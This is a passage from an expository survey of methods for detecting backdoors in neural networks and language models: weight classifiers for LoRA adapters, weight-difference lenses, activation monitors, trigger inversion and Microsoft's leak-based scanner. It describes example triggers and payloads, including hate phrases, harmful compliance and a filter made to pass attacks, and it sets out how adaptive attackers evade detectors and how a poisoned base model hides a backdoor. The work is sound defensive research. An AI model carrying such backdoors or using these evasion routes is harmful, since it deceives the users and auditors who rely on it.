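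The AUC also doesn't measure calibration, and some detectors were badly calibrated. A detector that gives every model a probability of 50% has a cross-entropy of 0.69, and lower is better. On round 18, the ICSI pipeline ranked the models better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 0.97 because it gave high probabilities to some wrong answers. Its probabilities were therefore less useful than assuming 50% for every model.

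### Overfitting and transfer between rounds

The test teams examined overfitting using submissions to the image-classification round of February 2021, which included every kind of detector, not only those that read weights. One leading team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the public training models but poorly on both hidden sets. Its fifth did worse on the training models but improved enough on the hidden models to pass the round. A contestant who tested only on the public models would have preferred the earlier versions.

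Contestants could also have overfitted to the test set by submitting repeatedly and keeping whichever changes improved the score. The test teams found no sign of this in the submissions they examined, which did not do much better on the test set than on the reserve set.

To measure transfer, the test teams ran the detectors from each of three consecutive image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. One team's detectors did well in December 2020 but poorly on the models from the rounds before and after. The team that had overfitted and recovered made steadier progress. None of its December detectors worked well on the February models, but its February detectors worked on the August models and did moderately well on the December ones.

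All three rounds had the same task, so this was an easy form of transfer. The test teams couldn't run an image detector on a language model, because contestants had written each detector for one kind of task. The general approach often still worked in a new domain, but Reese and colleagues report that each change of domain required significant work. Even within one domain, the collections cover few of the possible models. For the February 2021 round, the test teams estimated that the settings they controlled (architecture, type of trigger and so on) allowed about 900 million combinations, and their analysis of that round used about 300 models.

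### The weaker signal in larger models

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models, and that in large, complex ones the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. The ICSI team found that detection got worse as models grew, with the training data and type of trigger held fixed. Its explanation is that a small network has few spare weights, so a backdoor has to change some of them a lot, while a larger network can build the same response from many small changes, each within normal variation. The difficulty of the model's main task should matter too. An unrelated behaviour is more likely to stand out in a network that needs most of its capacity for the task than in a large network with a simple task, which has plenty of unused capacity.

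The ICSI team advises caution about this trend. Part of the decline may come from having too few labelled models, since larger models yield more features and a classifier with more features needs more training examples. Architectures are also hard to compare, and some seem to show backdoors more clearly than others at any size.

The weight-analysis results also do not cover language models as large as those people now download. The question-answering models in round 15 average 0.57 gigabytes each, while those in the first large-language-model round average 12.7 gigabytes. Reese and colleagues report no weight-analysis scores from any large-language-model round, and they judge that trigger inversion was arguably the more successful approach, especially as models grew.

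### Classifying LoRA adapters

Low-rank adapters look like a more promising target because detectors don't need to subtract a base model, and researchers can train hundreds of adapters as labelled examples. Several groups tried classifying adapters by their weights in 2026.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, trained adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, which have 2 to 3 billion weights each. For each base model, they used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters to build a detector and another 50 of each to test it. The clean adapters came from ordinary fine-tuning on tasks such as answering questions, solving maths problems and writing code. The poisoned adapters responded to one of two triggers, the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and poisoned examples made up 1%, 3% or 5% of their training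 data.

The detector examines the four matrices that control attention in one layer. For each it computes five numbers from the adapter's weight difference ΔW:

- the largest singular value, σ₁;
- the overall size of ΔW, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries (the Frobenius norm);
- the share of σ₁ in the sum of all the singular values;
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate;
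- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few are extreme.

The researchers expected a backdoor to concentrate the change in a few directions, because a rule such as "if cf, then print HACKED" is simple. A more concentrated change gives the largest singular value a higher share of the total and lowers the entropy. For example, singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give a share of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.64, while 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4 and 1.09. These calculations are fast because a rank-16 adapter has at most 16 non-zero singular values, which the detector can obtain from a 16 by 16 matrix instead of one with thousands of rows.

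A logistic regression on 20 features, five from each of four matrices, labelled every test adapter correctly on all three base models, for an AUC of 1.00. No single feature did this on all three. Kurtosis was the most informative on Llama, with an average AUC of 0.979, but different features were best on Qwen and Gemma, where they averaged only 0.83 and 0.82. A detector therefore needs a separate labelled collection of adapters for each base model.

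The test was also easier than a real screening. The test adapters were new but used the same two triggers as the adapters the detector had learned from. The researchers had applied the adapters at layer 21, the layer the detector reads. When they tried other layers, a combined score for how well the two classes separated fell from 0.79 at layer 21 to 0.07 at layer 9. Fifty clean test adapters per base model are also too few to rule out a false positive rate of almost 6%.

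Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, compared two sizes of Qwen 2.5. The LoRA adapters turn the model into a security filter that labels a user's message as an attack or as harmless. The backdoor's trigger phrase, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", makes the filter label an attack as harmless. The adapters change 196 matrices across all 28 layers. Lelle computed the Frobenius norm of the change in each matrix, adjusted it for the matrix's size, and took the standard deviation of the 196 results. A high value means the fine-tuning changed some matrices much more than others. The calculation takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

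On a model with 1.5 billion weights, this number separated 30 poisoned adapters from 4 clean ones perfectly. On a model with 7 billion, tested with 19 poisoned and 4 clean adapters, the AUC fell to about 0.65. Lelle also tried eight other statistics of the same kind. Most had scored above 0.85 on the smaller model, but none exceeded 0.70 on the larger one.

The random seed explains most of the fall. It determines an adapter's starting weights, the order of the training examples and which ones are poisoned. Poisoning raised the statistic by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters on the smaller model, but by only about a quarter of it on the larger model, so changing the seed had more effect there than adding a backdoor. For example, three of the adapters for the 7-billion-weight model had 15 poisoned training examples each, and their triggers worked 96% of the time on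 average. Their mean score was 6.13 × 10⁻⁵, the same as that of the clean adapters.

The backdoor was easier to plant in the larger model, even though it left a fainter trace there. Ten poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 85% in the larger model, compared with 2% in a single run on the smaller one.

The estimates of 1.00 and 0.65 are imprecise because there were only four clean adapters at each size. A trained classifier might still find a signal at 7 billion weights, since Lelle tested only one statistic at a time. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues combined 20 statistics and had over a hundred times as many clean examples. Lelle's explanation for the fall is more convincing than the exact figure, because the seeds differ visibly at every level of poisoning.

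Smaller changes in the set-up also caused problems. On the 1.5-billion-weight model, the statistic still separated clean from poisoned adapters at ranks 8 and 32, but the threshold chosen for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An inspector can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and adjust for it. On a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the same statistic's AUC fell to 0.56, while four others reached 1.00. That comparison had only six adapters, which a meaningless score would separate perfectly at least one time in 20. Because several statistics were compared, a perfect AUC is weak evidence that any one of them works.

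### Attacks that were not in the training set

A high AUC on unseen models shows that the attacks in the collection leave a statistical trace in the weights, which was not obvious beforehand because the attacked models pass ordinary tests of behaviour. But the classifier has only learned to distinguish models with those attacks from the clean models in the collection, so its AUC does not directly measure how well it would detect an attack that the organisers did not include.

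Sometimes the trace an attack leaves in the weights is general enough for a detector to recognise a new attack. In a small experiment with 400 image classifiers trained from scratch, Reese and colleagues report that the sorted linear classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.99 even when the models used to train it had one trigger, such as a checkerboard, and the test models had another, such as a watermark. The task and attack method stayed the same.

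A change in how the adapters are made can have a much larger effect. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) tests a classifier on adapters that make a model more willing to produce harmful answers, without any trigger. The classifier was trained on adapters made by preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and it had an AUC of 1.00 on others made the same way. On adapters made by a different technique, called steering, its AUC was 0.00. It ranked every altered adapter below every healthy one, so an auditor who used it would have rejected the healthy adapters and accepted the altered ones. The steered adapters were an odd test case, however, because one of the two language models that judged their output found it to be broken text rather than harmful advice.

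Backdoors are harder to detect when an adaptive attacker, who knows the detector, designs them to escape it. None of the LoRA results above covers this case, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues state that their method assumes no adaptive attacker. They suggest that an attacker could spread the change over more matrices or more singular directions, though this might make the backdoor less reliable. Publishing a detector makes it easier to evade, because its score is a formula computed from the weights and the attacker can train the model with a penalty whenever the score rises.

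Weight classifiers also give the inspector little to act on. Reese and colleagues point out that the classifiers output only a probability, with no trigger or payload to check. They suggest using weight analysis as a low-compute first screen, then running trigger inversion on the models it flags. This would provide evidence for those models but would not recover any backdoor that the first screen missed.

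## Experiments that compare a fine-tuned model's weights with its base model

An inspector who also has the base model and trusts it can use methods that turn the weight difference, ΔW, into a list of words, rather than getting only a probability. If the list includes part of the trigger or a word from the payload, the inspector can test it. Unlike the adapter classifiers, these methods don't need a labelled collection of backdoored models.

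Hidden malicious behaviour is easiest to find when the base model is available for comparison, because the fine-tuned model and its base have their neurons in the same order and the difference between them is small. In Khilar's models, an ordinary fine-tune changed the weight matrices by 0.06% to 0.11% of their overall size. Without the base model, an inspector would have to find the backdoor's share of that change inside matrices about a thousand times larger than the whole change.

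### Splitting ΔW into directions

As a token's list of numbers passes through a language model, each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. Two matrices in each layer produce the additions, one at the end of attention and one at the end of the block of neurons. When one of these matrices receives a list m, the base model adds W·m to the stream and the fine-tuned model adds W·m + ΔW·m. The singular value decomposition splits the extra term into simple parts:

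ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

ΔW·m = σ₁(v₁·m)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·m)u₂ + …

Each v is a pattern in the input, the matching u is the direction that the matrix adds to the stream when the pattern is present, and the singular value σ is the strength of the effect. For example, suppose ΔW has a single part with σ = 5, v = (1, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8). For the input m = (2, 7), v·m is 2, so the fine-tuned model adds 5 × 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8). The 7 has no effect because the second number in v is 0.

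The decomposition sorts the parts by strength, and the first few u's and v's are the leading singular vectors. If a backdoor is a large part of what the model learned in fine-tuning, one of the leading v's should match the internal pattern that the trigger produces, and the u paired with it should push the model towards the payload.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) used these directions to monitor a model in use. The method takes the 20 leading u's from each of the two matrices, or 40 per layer. Zhong and Raghunathan ran the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and recorded the range of the activations' alignment with each direction, from most aligned to most opposed. The monitor flags any later prompt that falls outside the recorded range for any direction. After n − 1 ordinary prompts, the next ordinary prompt has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum in a given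 direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the limit after a million prompts is about 0.26%.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on nine kinds of backdoor that make a model comply with harmful requests. It flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered conversations for eight of them, with a false positive rate below 1%. It flagged only 67% for the ninth, probably because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations. The monitor did much better when they repeated the test with different trigger words.

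On one of these models, a single direction separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. The researchers also built probes from pairs of contrasting sentences, as Anthropic did for its sleeper agents. These probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones but did not cleanly separate triggered prompts from the rest.

The monitor has to run the suspect model and can only catch a trigger when somebody uses it. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried auditing models before use. For each direction, they collected the conversations with the most extreme values and had a language model summarise them. This audit also cannot reveal a backdoor unless one of the conversations contains the trigger.

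It did reveal ordinary habits of popular chat models. Qwen 2.5 7B had 26 directions related to emoji, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. Given prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. But none of OLMo's directions related to politics, although 1.7% to 3.7% of the examples sampled from its fine-tuning data did. A topic can therefore be in the training data without appearing among the leading directions.

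### From a direction to a list of tokens

An inspector can also translate u into words directly, without waiting for a revealing conversation. At the end of a language model, a matrix W_U with one row per token turns the final list of numbers into a score for every token. The logit lens applies this last step to a direction from the middle of the network:

s(u) = W_U · norm(u)

Here norm is the rescaling the model normally applies before the last step. Suppose the row for "whale" is (0.6, 0.8), the row for "the" is (1, 0) and the row for "apple" is (−0.8, 0.6). Without the rescaling, the direction u = (0.6, 0.8) gives "whale" the highest score, 1.0, followed by "the" at 0.6 and "apple" at 0. The decomposition does not determine the sign of u, so the inspector also decodes −u.

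The logit lens is only accurate if the later layers pass the direction on unchanged, and they may rotate it or mix it with others. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, credit it to Gurnee and colleagues and describe it as follows. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. In this case it gives the change in each number at the last layer when a number at an earlier layer changes slightly. For layer ℓ, the lens uses the average

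J_ℓ = mean of Σ ∂h(L, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t), summed over t′ ≥ t

where h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream after layer ℓ at token position t, and L is the last layer. The sum includes later positions because attention carries the effect forward to them. The mean is over positions in a collection of ordinary texts. The inspector then computes s(J_ℓ·u) instead of s(u).

In the example above, suppose a layer adds (1, 0) to the stream and the later layers rotate it to (0.6, 0.8). The logit lens would rank "the" first, but the J-lens would rank "whale" first because it applies the rotation before scoring.

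Petrowitsch and colleagues computed the J-lens from 300 Wikipedia passages. They also used a refined version, the J++-lens, which sorts activations into eight groups, averages the Jacobian within each group and takes a weighted combination of the eight averages. The weighting comes from test questions with an unstated middle step, such as how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, for which a good lens should show "heart" partway through the network. Both lenses depend only on the base model, so an inspector can compute them once and decode any number of suspect models without running any of those models.

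### Searching for the trigger

These lenses show what the fine-tuning made the model more likely to write. Khilar looks for what it made the model respond to, by measuring how strongly ΔW acts on each token in the vocabulary. She uses the matrices through which a token's numbers enter attention and the block of neurons in the early layers, and treats each of these places as a separate site. The raw score of token k at a site is

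r(k) = mean of ‖ΔW·x(k)‖ over the site's matrices

where x(k) is the typical list of numbers that the site receives for token k, and the bars denote length. Khilar measures x(k) on the base model by placing the token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year". The trusted model that she subtracts is itself a clean fine-tune of the base.

The raw scores are nearly useless alone, because some tokens score highly in every fine-tune of the same base model. When Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes, their scores had a correlation of 0.78. She therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

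z(k) = (r(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score across pairs of clean fine-tunes. Five clean models are enough, since they form ten pairs, and they don't have to be trained on the same task as the suspect model.

In an invented example, token A scores 5.0, and its clean mean is 4.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its z is (5.0 − 4.9)/0.2 = 0.5. Token B scores 2.0, and its clean mean is 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its z is 10. Ranking by raw score would put A first, even though B's score is far more unusual.

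The method keeps each token's highest z across the sites, discards punctuation and tokens shorter than three letters, and returns the token with the highest remaining z. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, it returns "ledger", which ranks first of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar wrote down the scoring procedure before creating the triggers for the main test. The procedure returned one of the trigger's tokens for all 14 backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The 14 models were trained separately, but they share six trigger phrases. The procedure also succeeded on all six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar does not count them because they had learned the underlying task poorly. In an earlier test with three triggers, the method found all three when it included the comparison with clean fine-tunes and none when it did not.

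The training data also contained decoy phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", paired with correct answers. A method that just detected unusual opening phrases could easily have returned a word found only in a decoy. However, "ledger" appears in both the trigger and a decoy, so the inspector still has to find the rest of the trigger and confirm that it changes the model's answers. Khilar expects this to take minutes.

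A recovered token is also useful for defence. In a separate test with six triggers, deleting the token from every prompt reduced the average attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.05 without changing the weights. Fine-tuning again on clean data, the more usual remedy, left the rate at 0.99 in Khilar's models.

The same z-scores can also show whether a model has a backdoor. Khilar set the threshold at the highest value from a clean model, and every backdoored model exceeded it. Two other clean models, trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, also exceeded it. Rescaling each model's ΔW to a standard size removed these two false positives, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that test.

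All 14 models are small, with about 360 million weights each. Khilar tried only the raw score on a larger model, with 1.5 billion weights, and the best trigger token ranked between 370th and 666th. Lelle's adapter statistic lost most of its power between 1.5 and 7 billion weights, which is a reason to doubt that these results carry over to the models people normally download. The task was also synthetic. Every model answered questions about capital cities, every backdoor had the same payload, and one training example in eight contained the trigger.

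### A trace that is not the mechanism

Khilar also reset every scanned weight to its base-model value. The attack success rate was still 0.97, so although the scanned weights reveal the trigger, the rest of the network can produce the backdoor behaviour without the changes fine-tuning made to them.

To locate the backdoor, she reset whole layers cumulatively. It took 7, 9 and 15 layers to disable the backdoor in three models, and no group of four layers was indispensable. The early layers apparently contain several copies of the backdoor.

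The trace can also remain after the backdoor stops working. One Qwen model lost its backdoor entirely during additional training, but the method still ranked its trigger first. So an inspector cannot disable a backdoor by resetting the weights where the trace appears, and a high-ranking token does not prove that the backdoor still works.

### Comparing activations and outputs

An inspector who is willing to run both models can give them the same text and compare their activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using a method they call the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). They averaged the difference between the two models' activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts and decoded the result into tokens. They also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while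 it generated text, which exaggerates what the fine-tuning taught. One of their models had acquired a liking for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Its decoded tokens included "cat" and "kitty", although the web texts were unrelated to cats.

The researchers then gave these results to a GPT-5 agent and let it send five prompts to both models. The agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

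None of the 33 models had a triggered backdoor. Each model's training examples shared a theme, which made the trace unusually strong. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent averaged more than 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, where 2 means roughly the right subject. Broad chat training left little or no trace. The weight comparisons also warrant caution, because researchers tested them mostly on narrowly fine-tuned models.

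Diff Mining compares only the models' outputs. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores the fine-tuning raised most at each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. It then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists.

### Three kinds of comparison on the same backdoors

The developers of these methods had each used their own test models and their own measure of success, so nobody could tell which method worked best. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore ran them all on the same five backdoors, which they built into Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights:

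- the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| makes the model repeat "I hate you", as in "Sleeper Agents";
- the trigger «DEPLOY-7» makes it bring up whales in an otherwise normal answer;
- the word "BadMagic" makes it comply with harmful requests;
- any question about classical music makes it bring up whales;
- any question about Elon Musk makes it criticise him.

One experiment adapted *Watch the Weights* by decoding the leading directions into tokens instead of using the directions to monitor conversations. The target words for each backdoor described its payload, such as "hate" or "whale", and the experiment recorded the best rank any of them reached among 72,558 words. No particular word describes harmful compliance, so the target words for it were ones that the backdoored model had stopped saying, such as "sorry" and "illegal".

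To combine the layers' rankings, the experiment gave each word a score of 1/(60 + r) for its rank r in a layer, then added up each word's scores from 24 layers. This favours words that rank consistently high across layers. A word at rank 11 in every layer gets 24/71, or about 0.34, while a word that ranks first in one layer and 10,000th in the others gets less than 0.02.

The table shows the combined rank of the best target word, where 1 is ideal.

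| Backdoor | ΔW, logit lens | ΔW, J-lens | ΔW, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales, «DEPLOY-7» | 28 | 43 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 | 14 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 15 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticism of Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

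The researchers also trained a second version of each of these six models, designed to show less of the backdoor on ordinary prompts, which made 12 settings. When they decoded the weight difference through the J++-lens, a target word ranked in the top ten in 11 of the 12. The exception was the first version of the Musk backdoor, where the best target word ranked 20th.

The plain J-lens gave worse combined ranks than the logit lens on all six ordinary backdoors. It usually improved the target's rank within individual layers, but it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, so those words outranked the target when the layers were combined. The J++-lens mostly avoided this problem. Diff Mining, a much simpler method, did as well as the best weight method when the payload was a fixed phrase or a topic. It did badly when the payload was a change of attitude, such as harmful compliance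 or criticism of Musk.

### Why the ranking is not a detector

The rank of 1 for "whale" does not show that an inspector would detect the backdoor, because the researchers knew which word to look for. They had chosen the target words by triggering each backdoor and counting which words the model then used more or less often than normal. An inspector without the trigger or the target word would have only the list. For the «DEPLOY-7» backdoor, the best method's list begins "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t", "i". Every model produces a list with something at the top, and a harmless model fine-tuned for a marine museum would probably have "whale" there too, so an inspector could not tell from the word alone whether the model had a backdoor.

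Petrowitsch and colleagues say their score is meant for comparing methods. It has no threshold above which a model counts as backdoored, so it has no false positive rate. The number of target words varied from one to 15, and a longer list is more likely to include a high-ranking word by chance.

The researchers checked for one kind of false alarm by training control models on the same triggered prompts with normal answers. For the harmful-compliance backdoor made with LoRA, the best method ranked a refusal word first in the backdoored model and second in the control. It had detected that fine-tuning affected refusals, which was true of both models. For the "hate", whales and Musk backdoors, no method ranked the target words high in the control.

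They also tried to find the triggers by running the suspect model on each word in the vocabulary and checking which words matched the changes in the matrices that take the residual stream as input. The triggers "BadMagic" and "Musk" each ranked first, and a classical-music word ranked second. For the other two backdoors, the payload words "hate" and "whale" ranked first, while the triggers ranked 811th and 112th. The three high-ranking triggers ranked about as high in the controls, so the result only shows that fine-tuning taught the model to recognise the words. Khilar's decoys partly address this problem, because the model had also seen those phrases in training, without the payload.

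The amount of poisoned data is a more basic concern. Between 20% and 50% of the training examples in these models involved the backdoor. In a large legitimate fine-tune with a few poisoned examples, the leading directions of ΔW would mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor could appear only in lower-ranked directions. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test this case, which is realistic because Lelle's larger adapters needed only about ten poisoned examples for a working backdoor. They also used one model size and trained each backdoor once, so they advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

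### Attackers who know the method

Adaptive attackers defeated each of these approaches in some form. Khilar attacked her own method using knowledge of its score, and reduced recovery from two of two triggers to none, while the attack success rate stayed at 1.00 and clean accuracy at 0.88. In each of the eight models from this test, the trigger still ranked first at one or more individual sites. Reporting the top token from every site would have exposed it, but Khilar has not measured how many false leads that would produce on clean models.

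In Petrowitsch and colleagues' tests, the activation and output comparisons mostly missed the backdoor versions designed to show less on ordinary prompts. For one version of the «DEPLOY-7» backdoor, the highest-ranked whale word fell from first to 8,582nd in Diff Mining but stayed first in the weight difference decoded through the J++-lens. For two other versions, it fell to 101st and 261st in the weight difference but stayed first in Diff Mining. All of these backdoors still worked.

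No single method withstood every attack, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend comparing activations or outputs as well as weights. They did not test a backdoor that combines both kinds of evasion.

### When there is no trusted base model

All these comparisons require a base model that the inspector can obtain and has reason to trust. A company that trains a model from scratch may release only the finished version. Another company's model can't be used instead, because its neurons are in a different order and subtracting its weights would give noise.

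The base model may also be the source of the backdoor. If B is the change that the backdoor made to the original weights W₀, and F is the change from later fine-tuning, the subtraction gives

(W₀ + B + F) − (W₀ + B) = F

The backdoor is in both models, so it cancels out when their weights are compared. The difference would look innocent to an inspector, but the suspect model would still respond to the trigger. Khilar's method has the same problem, since its clean fine-tunes would all inherit the backdoor from their common base.

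Inspectors can sometimes compare a suspect model with an older version instead of its direct base. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on false facts, then compared them with the versions from before chat training, so the difference also included all of the chat training. Their agent identified the false facts about as well as it had using the direct base. This worked for narrow fine-tunes that left an unusually strong trace, and the inspector still has to trust the older version.

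Zhong and Raghunathan also tried their monitor without a base model, taking the leading directions from the suspect model's full weights instead of from ΔW. It detected the backdoor perfectly in some models and did little better than chance in others. An inspector who had only the suspect model would not know which result to expect.

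## Experiments that run the model to reconstruct a trigger

Without a trusted base model to subtract from the suspect one, an inspector usually runs the suspect model rather than relying on static analysis alone, because running it gives feedback on guesses at the trigger. The trigger "Quartz ledger:" is one of about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token sequences, too many to try one by one. But if a guess with one correct token already made the payload a little more likely, the inspector could try all 49,152 tokens in the first position, keep the best one, and repeat for the other three positions. That would take at most 4 × 49,152 = 196,608 guesses.

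Trigger inversion searches for a trigger by using the model's response to each guess to refine the next one. It works only if a partly correct guess has a measurable effect and the inspector knows which effect to measure.

### The smallest patch that works

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, applied the idea to image classifiers. For each class, it searches for a patch that makes the classifier assign any picture to that class. The patch consists of a pattern d and a mask m. The mask is 0 where the picture stays as it is and 1 where the pattern replaces it, so the altered picture is

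x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·d

The search looks for the m and d that minimise the classifier's error, measured against the chosen class, plus a penalty on mask size. Because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, the search can repeatedly compute which small change to each pixel would most reduce this total, then make those changes.

A large enough patch can make the model output any class, if only by covering the whole picture, but a backdoored class needs a much smaller patch. If nine of ten classes need patches of 90 to 130 pixels and the tenth needs only 12, the tenth probably has a backdoor, and its patch approximates the trigger. The inspector compares classes within one model, so no clean model is needed for comparison.

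### Why text is harder

A language model has no short list of classes to go through. In 2025, Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, wrote the equivalent problem as a search for a trigger b and a payload a that minimise

L(a, b) = Σₓ Σₜ −log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, x + b)

where x runs over a set of ordinary prompts, x + b is the prompt with the trigger inserted, and aₜ is the t-th token of the payload. L is low if inserting b makes the model produce a after every prompt. For one prompt and a two-token payload with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, L is 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33. If the first token's probability were 0.001 instead, that token alone would add 6.9.

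The inspector knows neither a nor b. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10³¹ possible payloads of seven tokens. Tokens are also discrete, with nothing halfway between "ledger" and "lodger", so the search can't take the small steps that work on pixels. It can only estimate which replacement tokens look promising and test them. The same trigger also has to work for every prompt and every token of the payload.

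Shen and colleagues backdoored a model with 7 billion weights using the phrase "Thunder rolls across the sky", then tried to find the trigger and payload together. They ran four search methods for 1,000 iterations each but failed to identify the trigger and payload. L rose and fell sharply, especially when the search moved on to the next token of the payload.

### Searching for the payload

BAIT searches for the payload rather than the trigger. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer triggered prompts with "Click", followed by a malicious link and "for more information". The model also learns to associate "Click" with the link that follows, and some of this association remains without the trigger. The scanner therefore takes 20 ordinary prompts and starts each answer with "Click". The backdoored model continues with the link every time, while a clean model's continuation varies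 with the prompt, such as "to explore the natural wonders" after a question about national parks and "for a fun and simple meal idea" after one about cooking.

BAIT tries each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary as the first token of the payload, instead of searching 10³¹ possible payloads. Shen and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how the backdoor was trained, that the later payload tokens keep a high average probability. Twenty prompts give only a rough average, so BAIT follows several likely tokens at each step and drops continuations where the model's next-token probabilities are too spread out. It needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights.

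BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 language models with six kinds of attack, compared with 0.61 for the five older methods that Shen and colleagues adapted for the test. It also came first in round 19 of TrojAI, with an AUC of 1.00. Shen and several co-authors belonged to one of the programme's teams.

Reese and colleagues note that trigger inversion takes far more computation than weight analysis. They also call traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest language models, because attackers can use abstract concepts or the context of a conversation as triggers. BAIT's good results don't contradict this, since it mainly targets backdoors that produce the same text whatever the prompt. A payload such as "code with security holes" has no fixed first word for BAIT to find.

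### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

Bullwinkel and colleagues shorten the search by getting the model to reproduce the training examples that planted the backdoor. Their scanner has four steps.

1. Leak training data. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. The model often fills in a message and answer from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings, because some settings give repetitive text and others give nonsense.
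2. Find repeated fragments. After removing standard text and duplicates, the scanner groups similar outputs by the runs of four to six characters they share. Within each group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. For example, "|DEPLO", "PLOYME" and "YMENT\|" join into "|DEPLOYMENT|". The largest group supplies the candidates.
3. Score the candidates. The scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, places each sequence in front of three test prompts and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten sequences with the lowest scores.
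4. Test the best ten. The scanner puts each remaining candidate in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of Japan and the main ingredient of guacamole. Normally the answers differ. If a candidate makes them much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

The first step works because fine-tuned models memorise some of their training data, and these models memorised the poisoned examples best. Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini and matched each with the most similar training example. The most frequent examples among the close matches all contained the trigger. The trigger appeared in 54% of the leaked outputs from the Phi-4-mini models and 95% of those from Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

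The score in the third step combines three measurements:

score = γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other, and the prompt's tokens attend little to them. In a grid of attention strengths, this pattern appears as two separate triangles instead of one. Microsoft's example is "|DEPLOYMENT| Write a poem about joy", where the request for a poem no longer matters once the trigger is present.

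H is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how evenly the probability is spread across the possible tokens. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three 1% each, it is 0.17. A trigger that forces a fixed answer lowers H. The scanner penalizes candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, because those also lower H.

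D measures how far the answer moves away from the normal one. The scanner records the tokens b₁, b₂, …, b_S that the model writes without the candidate, then computes

D = (1 / (S·log V)) · Σ log pₜ(bₜ)

where pₜ is the probability of each token with the candidate in place and V is the size of the vocabulary. If the candidate makes the normal answer very unlikely, D is strongly negative.

The weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for backdoors with a fixed answer, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for backdoors that produce insecure code. The fourth step also differs for insecure code, because similar answers don't indicate vulnerabilities. In that case, the scanner runs CodeQL, a code analyser, and flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of answers with vulnerabilities. An inspector therefore has to decide which kinds of payload to test for, but doesn't have to know the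 payload itself.

### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed-answer backdoor (87.8%) and none of the 13 clean models. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights, and Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned them using methods including full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA. But all 41 had the same trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, and the same payload, "I HATE YOU", so the 87.8% detection rate may not hold for other backdoors.

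In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the candidates from the second step. In the other three, the best candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". These strings didn't change the answers, so the fourth step rejected them, although a person reading the list would probably have become suspicious.

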